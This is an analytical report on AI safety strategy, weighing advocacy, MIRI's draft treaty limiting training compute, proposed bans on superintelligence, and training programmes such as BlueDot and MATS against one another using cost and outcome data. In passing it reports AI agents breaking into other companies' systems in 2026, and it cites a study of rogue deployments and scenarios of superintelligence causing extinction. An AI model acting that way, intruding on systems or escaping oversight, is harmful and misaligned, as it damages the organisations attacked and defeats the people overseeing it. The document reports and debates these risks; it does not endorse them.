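Somebody has to work out what the rules should contain. Dafoe values research mainly for the assets it builds up for later decisions, and he did not expect early researchers to write the rules. In 2020 he predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI drawn up many years in advance was almost guaranteed to fail. He wanted people to try anyway, because the attempt would teach them what could go wrong and prepare them to write a better plan when one was needed.

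Dafoe's example is nuclear weapons. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to agree on controls in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on things Wells could not have known, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the technical details of bomb-making. It also depended on individuals. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, drew on the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concludes that the field needs experts in many subjects who can adapt what they know and who have the trust of the people making decisions. The example is only partly encouraging, since Oppenheimer had both expertise and access and the attempt at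 international control still failed.

The field needs different experts depending on where the danger comes from. If a single superintelligent system might soon take over, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups likely to build one. If AI changes the world more like electricity did, the danger may come from side effects, such as better sensors that make nuclear deterrence less stable, and no single developer would be at fault. Dafoe takes both possibilities seriously, so he favours a broad portfolio.

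Advocates reply that there is no longer time to build a field before campaigning. Michael Dickens, in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, agrees that the ideal would be to spend 10 to 20 years building a field, let a consensus form and then campaign for it, but he expects that by then it would probably be too late to do anything about transformative AI. Lintz (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, argued that shorter timelines, Donald Trump's presidency and other changes had made many existing governance strategies obsolete.

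Dafoe's model partly allows for this. He noted that written answers become more valuable as a problem grows urgent and demands a written solution, and by 2026 legislators were considering bills. Disagreement remains over expertise. Dickens thinks governments lack the will to regulate AI far more than they lack knowledge of it, and suspects that teaching officials about AI in general does more harm than good. He argues that governments often hire their experts from AI companies, and that officials who learn how powerful AI could become may decide to race to build it.

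### The argument for advocacy over research

The research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned Dickens's September 2025 report, but the views in it are his own. He spent three months on it, has no background in policy, and warns that he spent only an hour on some topics that could have filled a dissertation. He mainly argues that technical and policy research reduce risk only if governments and companies adopt the results, and that too few people work on getting them adopted.

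Rethink Priorities' executive summary of the report cites quick estimates that implementation (drafting laws, briefing officials and communicating with the public) receives less than 10 percent as much funding as all research. Jason Green-Lowe estimated from LinkedIn data that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. Under the logarithmic rule, if the work were equally tractable in each case, the next dollar would do over ten times as much good in implementation as in research, and an extra advocate would do three times as much good as an extra governance researcher.

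These multiples are only as reliable as the counts behind them. Dickens admits that he did not seriously try to estimate how much work goes into research versus policy or advocacy, and relies on his sense that research gets much more. Job titles are also a rough guide, since someone with the title of researcher may spend half the week briefing legislators. BlueDot's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* reached a similar conclusion from about 30 interviews, mostly in the UK, though some interviewees were campaigners.

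The first few people in a neglected research field usually make the easiest discoveries, but a small policy campaign against a rich opponent may have no easy victories left. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reports that technology executives and investors put more than $100m into a political network to resist AI regulation.

Dickens's second reason for passing over technical research is that other people are already looking for its gaps. AI companies fund a lot of safety research, and several grant-makers seek neglected directions. Companies also spend money on policy, but he thinks they mostly use it to oppose safety rules.

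A field can be neglected because it is hopeless, so he also has to show that advocacy could work. He thinks neither alignment research nor policy is likely to succeed, but he is more optimistic about policy. Researchers know enough about alignment to be fairly confident that they are nowhere near solving it, whereas nobody is sure what it would take to pass good regulation. The public favours regulation, although Congress and the Trump administration did not when he wrote. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, which failed only because the governor vetoed it. He also thought the 2026 elections might produce a friendlier Congress, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* later reported that the elections had favoured candidates who back regulation.

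This is reasonable evidence that moderate laws can pass, but weaker evidence that the moratorium Dickens most wants could, since it would cost companies and governments far more than SB 1047 would have. Public support may also be shallow. In a 2023 YouGov poll he cites, people worried about extinction from AI but ranked it only sixth among possible causes of extinction.

His two main proposals on extinction risk are to talk to policymakers about it, repeatedly and plainly, and to write bills, because a politician who would gladly sponsor a law may never draft one. Specialist law firms can do most of the drafting, using existing policy research. He also cites a 2009 book, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which found that most factors did not predict whether lobbying would succeed. One of the best predictors was how many of the lobbyists had worked in government, so he advises advocacy groups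 to hire people with that experience.

### From alignment research to a worldwide halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked on alignment for about 20 years before it made policy and public communication its priority. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Its last big research push began in 2017, and Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the push had "largely failed" by the end of 2020.

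The institute then lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 was better than some of its staff had expected and partly because most other researchers seemed to be avoiding the core difficulties. Malo Bourgon, the institute's head, said in his Senate statement (*Malo Bourgon Statement*) that alignment was solvable in principle but might take generations of research.

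Meanwhile, politics began to look slightly less hopeless. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a 2023 Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

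MIRI still considered its policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan had even worse odds. Not all of its staff agreed with the change. One argued in a footnote to the announcement that the institute was best at research, and that technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade officials and company leaders than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

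By 2026 the institute had plenty of attention. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked a year since the bestselling book of the same name, which a congressman had held up in the chambers of Congress. It is hard to tell how much the institute itself changed the debate, because AI agents had also begun breaking into other companies' systems that summer, which would have alarmed politicians anyway.

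The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024). The institute refuses to soften this message, even if some people discount it or stop inviting its staff to meetings, because it thinks a milder message would not motivate such drastic action.

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets it out in full. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. A new technical body would monitor compliance. The table gives the main limits, from MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Training is measured in floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic, and computing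 power in H100s, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²² operations | The developer reports its code and data, and needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors. |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for specialised uses such as medicine |
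| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 | The chips move to a monitored facility. |
| Research on much more efficient training or better AI chips | The technical body reviews it, or the treaty bans it. |
| Leaving the treaty | Twelve months' notice, during which the others may make sure that the departing state cannot build superintelligence |

These limits are far below current practice. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and by 2025 about 30 models had been. The limits on chips and on training also reinforce each other. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, someone secretly running 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Reaching the post-training limit would take about six months. More efficient methods would also achieve more with the same number of operations, so the draft restricts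 research as well as hardware.

Enforcement is the hardest part. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that verifying compliance is difficult, particularly telling benign AI work from dangerous work. If sanctions and other measures fail, the draft allows targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence, which could start a war. MIRI replies that states which grasp the danger might attack anyway, and that inspections and a way to settle disputes would make such attacks less likely.

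Nobody expects governments to sign such a treaty straight away. MIRI suggests they start with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then add secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. If even that proves impossible, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project if governments later decide they must.

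### Rules for building AI, or a ban on building it

Most proposed laws would let companies keep building more powerful AI under certain conditions, such as testing their models, admitting outside inspectors or publishing a safety policy. Dickens likes the idea of making those policies legally binding, so that a company could not delete a promise it had failed to keep.

Whether such rules are enough depends largely on how hard alignment is. If careful developers can probably make powerful AI safe, a law that forces the others to be equally careful removes much of the danger, and a ban gives up the benefits. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. On that view, building it would kill everyone even if an inspector had confirmed that the company followed every rule.

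Advocates of a ban also disagree with their critics about which mistake would be worse. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Katja Grace (2026) writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* that she thinks stopping AI too much would do tiny harm compared with stopping it too little, and that society would be unlikely to forget to start again. She compares the opposite view to a person on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never being warm again.

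*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both the US and the UK. The US bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, shows how hard a ban is to write. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A ban based on what a model can do also depends on tests that can miss abilities. Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit on it catches harmless models and has to be lowered as training methods improve.

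Some positions fall in between. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants a government agency for AI and would consider a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Dickens suggests a rule that would require companies to stop training larger systems if a specific warning sign appeared, until they had fixed the problem. This rule would resemble a safety framework, except that the company could not rewrite it.

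The two camps can often support the same bill. MIRI welcomed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on evaluating AI risks as an exciting step, though it falls far short of a halt. Dickens considers a moratorium the best outcome, yet his top projects would also suit someone who wanted only mandatory testing. For the most ambitious bills, he thinks someone should be able to trace a causal path from the law's passage to humanity's survival.

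### What slowing down could cost

Regulation might slow careful developers more than reckless ones. If the careful developers are a year ahead and plan to spend that year on safety, a law that delays only them by nine months leaves three months for that work. A national law avoids this problem among domestic companies because it binds the reckless ones too, but it does not bind developers abroad. Dickens acknowledges the objection, says the outcome is avoidable and takes it as a reason to prefer global cooperation, but does not argue the point further.

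The reply therefore depends on China, and the signs are mixed. MIRI has compiled official Chinese statements that show a willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in 2026 to discuss AI safety. Yet when American AI companies proposed a slowdown that September, China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A government could reject a plan from its rival's companies and still accept a treaty between equals, but nobody has tested this yet.

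Scientists may find it easier than governments to agree across borders. Dickens relays the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that leading AI researchers could jointly refuse to build advanced AI, much as biologists agreed in 1975 to avoid dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Company leaders would probably not sign, but they might struggle to find staff if most top researchers did. Anyone can break a voluntary pact, though, as a few scientists did with the one against human cloning.

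Delay also does harm even if everyone slows down together, because people will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Dickens answers that a few decades of such losses are small compared with extinction, if future generations matter about as much as people alive today. Someone who gives future people much less weight need not accept that.

Delaying advanced AI would also delay any protection it might offer against other disasters. Dickens replies that people who study such risks generally put the danger from AI at ten to a hundred times that from everything else combined. Ord's estimates, which Dafoe reports, put the two much closer together, with a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century and about 9 percent from the other listed risks combined. Even on Ord's figures, a ten-year delay would reduce total risk if it cut the danger from AI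 by more than about a tenth, because it would add at most about 0.9 percentage points of other risk if the 9 percent is spread evenly over the century.

### Whether advocacy backfires

Warnings about AI have backfired before. Dickens says that talk of AI's future importance led some people to start companies to build it first, and convinced others that their country had to beat China. He thinks this was predictable and avoidable. Advocates should stress that AI is dangerous whoever builds it, because warning only about someone else building it gives people a reason to race.

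Campaigners may also turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broader movement. It describes a March protest outside Anthropic's office that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, many with rather esoteric signs. A reader replied that some of the article's strategies, if used on a larger scale, risked tying the issue to the left, and that advocates should also appeal to the populist right in its own terms.

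Dickens looked at research on protests in general, because many people expect them to put the public off. Natural experiments, which compare places or times that differ for reasons outside the protesters' control, suggest protests change how people vote or raise turnout. A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues found that peaceful protests also increased support in the laboratory. Some evidence suggests that violent protests backfire, and the evidence on disruptive ones, such as blockades of company offices, is ambiguous.

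Dickens infers that if protests do not backfire, milder forms of advocacy probably don't either, but he admits he has no direct evidence for this. He also says the evidence on peaceful protests could be stronger. A bystander's reaction to a march may be weak evidence of how a senator's staff will react to a lobbyist who predicts human extinction, and a small and unusual movement could do harm even if the average movement does not. Dickens worries that people he respects believe, for reasons he does not understand, that advocacy backfires by default. His rough calculation favours talking to policymakers over organising protests.

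Opponents' campaigns can backfire too. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), an advocate claims that an industry group's attacks on Alex Bores helped him rise from single digits in the polls to a narrow defeat.

Some advocates doubt whether they can honestly campaign for a policy that might do harm. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, one speaker feels uneasy about shouting for a policy with at least a 20 percent chance of making things worse. The other replies that listeners mostly take away a more general message, that AI is dangerous and that there is a solution that doesn't involve building it. This is a fair defence of a slogan, but it works less well for a bill, because the details of a bill become law.

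### Weak laws and stronger ones

If advocates only manage to pass a weak law, politicians may feel that they have dealt with AI and move on, which Dickens calls "regulation fatigue". A weak national law could also bar states from passing their own laws, including stronger ones. But a weak law can create an agency, get companies used to reporting and give legislators something to amend.

Dickens briefly reviewed historical cases and came away with the impression that weak regulation leads to strong regulation more often than not, though he also found cases where it did not. The first environmental protections, for instance, were weak, and later ones strengthened them. So he is not very worried about imperfect laws. But environmental law had decades to improve, and he thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away.

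## The case for ecosystem-building: people, organisations and infrastructure

Testing models, researching alignment and drafting laws all require skills that few people have. Supporters of ecosystem-building argue that funding a good programme to find and train more of these people produces more of this work than spending the same money on the work directly.

### The multiplier argument

Suppose a researcher gives up a year of research to run a training course. If two of the participants stay in the field for five years each, and would never have entered it otherwise, the field has lost one year of work and gained ten. In general:

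extra work per dollar = N × s × V ÷ C

N is the number of participants, s is the share who change career because of the programme, V is the value of the work each of them then does, and C is the cost. (The QARY model, which counts quality-adjusted research years, is one way to measure V.)

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* applies this reasoning to BlueDot Impact, which runs short courses on AI safety. The courses had reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them were working full time in the field. If one in ten of those 1,000 would not have been working in it without the courses, BlueDot's staff of seven had added about 100 people to the field. In the formula, N is 7,000 and s is about 1.4 percent.

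80,000 Hours does not give a cost. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports that BlueDot had raised $35m. BlueDot had presumably not spent it all, so $35m is an upper limit on the cost.

| Share of the 1,000 careers that the courses caused | Extra careers | Cost of each, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 | $3.5m |
| 10 percent | 100 | $350,000 |
| 50 percent | 500 | $70,000 |

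Nobody has measured the share. The 10 percent figure is an illustration from 80,000 Hours, and the other two rows are just as consistent with what BlueDot has published.

The new recruits also need salaries, which come to $1m each if they work for five years at $200,000 a year. At a 10 percent share, recruitment adds about a third to the cost of the work. At 1 percent, it makes the work four and a half times as expensive, and a donor would do much better to hire an equally good person already looking for a job. The multiplier argument therefore holds only if suitable people, as well as money, are in short supply.

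Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, also points out that a graduate who gets a job enlarges the field only if nobody equally good would otherwise have taken that job. If half of BlueDot's 100 extra recruits beat equally good applicants, the courses added 50 people's work, and the cost per additional person doubles to $700,000.

V varies widely from person to person. 80,000 Hours argues that the best people are far more productive than their peers, so one exceptional recruit could justify a whole programme. A programme can also do harm by drawing people away from better work or putting off capable people with a poor introduction to the subject. 80,000 Hours thinks such cases are rare but admits that people who never got involved are hard to survey. It also considers itself a field-building organisation, so it is defending its own kind of work.

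The best general evidence for ecosystem-building is a survey of several hundred people in the field by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Over 60 percent named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path, though many of them might have entered the field without that project.

### The main kinds of programme

BlueDot Impact's courses, which take 25 to 40 hours each, come early in a career. They began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. By late 2026 BlueDot had trained over 10,000 people, raised $71m and awarded $12.6m in grants.

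MATS, a research fellowship, works with people who are closer to a job. Each cohort places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, and around 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out the weakest applications and graded the rest, and mentors then ranked the applicants who wanted to work with them. MATS costs far more per person than a short course and selects people who are already committed, so V is probably higher and s may be lower.

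Shared offices such as Constellation and LISA give people from different organisations a place to meet and hear about openings. LISA's staff also helped Catalyze Impact with a London incubation programme for eleven new organisations in the winter of 2024/25. Particular results are hard to attribute to an office because its tenants would have done some work without it.

Journalism funding reaches people who will never work on AI safety. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains writers and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms. It has also pledged $10m by the end of 2027 for mainstream and independent coverage of AI, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). Better-informed readers might support better policy. But Tani describes Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement, which gives sceptics a reason to discount reporting from newsrooms that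 take its money.

### Project Tailwind

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, its most ambitious attempt to create new organisations. The project compares AI with other dangerous industries. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance, but until recently AI had nothing similar. Somebody has to found such institutions, and markets will not pay for them, so Coefficient Giving is looking for "philanthropic founders" who care more about the problem than about profit.

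Would-be founders can apply with their own idea or pick one from a published list. Coefficient Giving is also sending out talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and hosting pitch days with partners. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists three funding ranges: $200,000 to $2m for a new idea, $2m to $20m for the next stage, and $20m to more than $200m for an organisation ready to grow.

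In grant-making, an organisation usually writes a proposal and a funder judges it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post from Coefficient Giving, describes an alternative in which the funder's staff identify a gap, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies or a lack of outside auditors, then headhunt a founder and help set up the project. The post acknowledges that this takes far more staff time per dollar, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals to make room for it.

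One reason to fund ecosystem-building now is that Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donors. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. If the new donors never appear, this reason no longer applies, and some of the new organisations may struggle to pay for their growth.

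Tailwind is too new to have results, but some earlier evidence suggests that programmes can produce organisations. Replying to Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd of MATS quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Kidd also quoted Jesse Hoogland, who thought MATS had brought forward Timaeus's research agenda by more than a year. Timaeus researchers later helped to found Resolution, so a fellowship's effects can continue for some time. But MATS picked these two successes, and founders may feel generous towards a programme that helped them.

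It is unclear whether the field lacks founders. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed about three years of published material for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), found no solid evidence of a shortage. She guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year and that perhaps only a few have much impact. A new organisation also needs a head of operations and senior researchers, and it may hire them away from groups that were already doing well.

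### What the outcome data can tell a donor

The table gives the main figures that training programmes report.

| Programme | Reported outcome | Sample and method |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2025 | About 95 percent of 106 alumni at AI safety organisations | 123 alumni chose to answer a survey; no response rate given |
| MATS, 2024 | 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS | Alumni survey with a 46 percent response rate |
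| BlueDot | 25 percent of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months | No definition of the roles, no sample size and no method |
| LASR Labs | 90 percent of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security | Appears only in recruitment posts |
| AI Safety Camp, 2024 | 5 to 10 percent of participants became researchers because of the camp, at $12,000 to $30,000 each | Outside assessment, commissioned by the camp |

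The newest of these surveys is hard to interpret. The cohort figures in MATS (2026) average about 95 percent of alumni in AI safety organisations and 81 percent in frontier AI companies, which can both be true only if most employers count as both. In its own commentary, MATS puts the share at safety organisations lower, at 50 to 80 percent or more depending on the cohort. It treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

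Survey respondents were also asked how MATS had helped them. They mentioned research skill most often (32 mentions), but a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21) together received more than twice as many mentions. These three benefits are worth less to the field than to the fellow, because a better CV may only help one good applicant beat another.

In the 2024 survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters infers that many of them would have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be reporting its success at selecting people as its effect on them. The 78 percent figure is also harder to use because it combines "possibly" with "probably", and someone who answers "possibly" may think the paper would most likely have appeared anyway.

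Thomas-Walters looked at 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group of any kind. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one published its full cost per outcome. Kairos, which supports university groups and other talent programmes, had just raised $50m after what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. The audit prompted one programme, ML4Good, to publish an assessment with a response rate, costs and caveats, but still no comparison group.

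Only AI Safety Camp, one of the least well funded of the 17, had paid for an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* tentatively concluded that creating researchers this way does slightly more good than funding a typical AI safety project, but that the answer depends heavily on the reader's views about AI safety. The cost per researcher in the table comes from Sam Holton's summary of the assessment and is less than a tenth of the $350,000 in the BlueDot example. But the assessment warns that people whose careers seemed to take off after the camp might not have needed it.

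A better study would cost little, since most programmes already score their applicants, reject the majority and keep their contact details. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were just accepted with those who just missed out, and checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months later, which is usually visible on LinkedIn. If the two groups are about equally able, the programme probably caused any difference between them. Initial ratings are noisy enough to make similar ability plausible. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior ones, the changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest had at first looked below average.

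Kidd answers that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, and that its best results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He opposes choosing fellows by lottery because senior mentors volunteer their time and want the best applicants. He also says that Coefficient Giving has studied MATS in detail but never published the results. A lottery would have the drawback he describes, but a study of past applicants needs no lottery and takes none of the mentors' time. It can also test the claim about speed by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find a first job.

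The near-miss study also has limits. Cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Rejected applicants often get into a similar fellowship, so the study would often compare one programme with another rather than with no programme. It would also leave out the strongest participants, who are never close to the cutoff. An ML4Good organiser expects the top three people in a cohort of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replies that those three are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. People near the cutoff are the right ones to study when a funder is deciding whether to pay for ten more places, but studying them is not enough to decide whether a programme should exist.

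### Who is in short supply

Junior researchers seem to be the least scarce. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. By comparison, 80,000 Hours counts just over a thousand people working full time in the whole field in 2025. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

These people lack supervisors. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that organisations had too few senior researchers who could mentor others. Each mentor can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, which leaves juniors with few places to gain the experience employers want. Interviewees expected automation to make this worse by reducing demand for routine technical work.

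In these conditions, another junior researcher adds little in the short term, while another research manager may enable several juniors to do useful work. Żurek notes that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so some people now competing for research jobs might do more good in management.

Managers, operations staff and field-builders are also hard to hire, and few programmes train them. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of only about 300 fellows in non-research programmes in 2026. It also says that IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for a fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Senior operations staff are especially scarce because employers want both experience and commitment to the cause, and Żurek says most candidates have only one of the two.

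The evidence on policy staff is thin because MATS carried out fewer governance interviews, but interviewees saw a need for people who understand the substance of AI policy and have worked in government. Many technically strong candidates do not know which agencies exist or how a bill becomes law, and reading does not fully make up for that. Interviewees therefore recommended placing fellows directly in congressional offices and agencies.

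Grant-makers may be the scarcest of all, though this is disputed. Żurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide. In its May post, Coefficient Giving said that a new grant-maker would probably direct more than $30m in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who has made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund objected that he could immediately name five good organisations able to absorb an extra $10m. Coefficient Giving replied that some grantees want other funders, that others could not use more money well enough to meet its funding standard, and that finding founders takes much longer than answering applications. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles by mid-October. It may have filled its vacancies, but outsiders can no longer assume that another willing applicant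 would lead to $30m in additional grants.

Most of this evidence comes from employers and training organisations describing their own needs, and Żurek warns that her review relies on a handful of them. Researchers could test these claims by recording how long jobs stay empty, how often employers readvertise them and whether the second-best candidate would have done nearly as well, but Thomas-Walters found no public study of this kind. Without such a study, the case for training managers and mentors looks stronger than the case for training more junior researchers, but how much stronger is unknown.

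### Whether the field has been feeding the companies

Some critics think field-building has made the danger worse, much as Dickens thinks public warnings did. Courses and fellowships teach talented people that AI will soon be immensely powerful, and some of them use their skills to build it.

Frontier developers recruit from the field. BlueDot Impact says that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and it cites interest from AI companies' hiring managers as a reason to take a course. A reputation for safety also helps a company attract staff. Fortune (2024) named Anthropic as the main beneficiary after Jan Leike, a safety leader at OpenAI, moved there. Funders have also supported developers directly. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's May post said that the funder's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

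V can be negative. Suppose a programme adds 100 careers, 70 in safety and 30 in making models more capable. If each of the 30 does twice as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the net effect is worth only ten safety careers. If each does three times as much harm, the programme has made things worse. MATS's 2025 figures cannot show whether V is negative, because they do not separate safety jobs at frontier companies from other jobs there.

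The criticism is more convincing when applied to the field's early years than to people graduating from safety courses now. When there were only a few AI companies, a handful of founders and early researchers could change how fast the technology developed. Today the companies can offer employees millions of dollars and would fill most jobs anyway, so one extra engineer from a safety course probably speeds them up very little. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher does less good at a company that would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

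Joe Carlsmith is unusually frank about the risks in his defence of working at a frontier developer. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), much of it studying whether AI might destroy humanity. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains why he left to help design the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave.

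Carlsmith thinks AI companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can. Companies can study the most capable models and publish what they find, show the public frightening model behaviour, set an example for the industry and support good regulation with technical authority. He expects Anthropic to do enough of this to outweigh its part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse when he imagines the current situation without Anthropic, but concedes that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would otherwise be doing.

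He also argues that he would not have to leave even if Anthropic turned out to do more harm than good. His decision depends on the effect of his own work, and he knows people whose safety work seems good to him even though their employers probably do harm. Even someone who mainly wants to slow AI down may help from inside, by improving how the company tests for danger or by getting it to back a pause.

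Carlsmith makes large concessions. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. One reader called the essay a complete case for not taking the job, and suggested that Carlsmith work towards an international treaty instead.

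Carlsmith's reasons apply best to people like him. He had published his views before he joined, took a specific job that suited him and negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there. He also plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave. A new graduate who joins a frontier company from a fellowship will rarely have any of these protections. His argument therefore gives field-builders a reason to support some moves into the companies, but it does not justify counting every such job as a success.

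Tailwind may help answer the objection, since Coefficient Giving particularly hopes to attract people who now work at frontier companies, and each founder who leaves one takes some expertise with them. But a company that loses its safety staff may become less careful, so whether a departure makes the company more dangerous depends on what the founder did there.

### Shared funders and shared beliefs

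Most of these programmes depend on the same few donors. Żurek thinks that well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, and she points out that it avoids whole categories of projects because of how it has to position itself. BlueDot has taken over one of Coefficient Giving's grant programmes, for people moving into the field, and Kairos's $50m came from Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its two main backers, also became the second funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grant round in 2026. A project that these donors dislike may therefore have fewer other sources of funding than the number of funders suggests.

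The field's hiring methods can also narrow its range of views. MATS's interviewees gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a recommendation from a trusted colleague, which favours people who already have connections. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking* (2026) describes a score for how closely each applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering. Checking whether applicants understand the subject is sensible, but if programmes select for agreement with the standard view, fewer people will be able to notice when that view is wrong.

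Carlsmith worries about the same thing on a smaller scale. So many safety-minded people now work at Anthropic that they may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise it, and one company's failure could affect a large part of the field. He decided to join anyway, accepting that he was adding to the problem.

Programmes have good reason to prefer committed people, who are less likely to end up building more capable AI. But Żurek notes that while people who care less about the cause at the start are more likely to leave the field later, programmes also have the most room to change their careers. Screening for commitment therefore tends to raise V and lower s.

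New donors could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving. Astralis, a European foundation, already pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. But 80,000 Hours expects that much of the next wave of donations could come after Anthropic goes public, in which case many of the new donors would owe their wealth to a frontier developer.

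## How the time left changes the ranking

A test of a new AI model can influence its developer within weeks, but a course for undergraduates may take most of a decade to produce an experienced researcher. People who agree about the value of both can still rank them differently if they expect transformative AI (AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did) at different times.

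### What arrives in time

Training can take years to produce results, and may take about eight for an undergraduate who goes on to a doctorate. Advocates may wait years for a legislature that will listen to them, then have only a few months to get a bill ready. Some technical research can't be done until the models it studies exist. For example, METR's 2026 study of rogue deployments would have revealed little about the much weaker models of 2023.

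Suppose transformative AI has the same chance, h, of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived yet. Work that takes d years to mature then has a probability of (1 − h)^d of being ready before it arrives.

| Years until the work matures | In time if h is 5 percent | In time if h is 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | 75 percent |
| 3 | 86 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 | 77 percent | 24 percent |
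| 8 | 66 percent | 10 percent |

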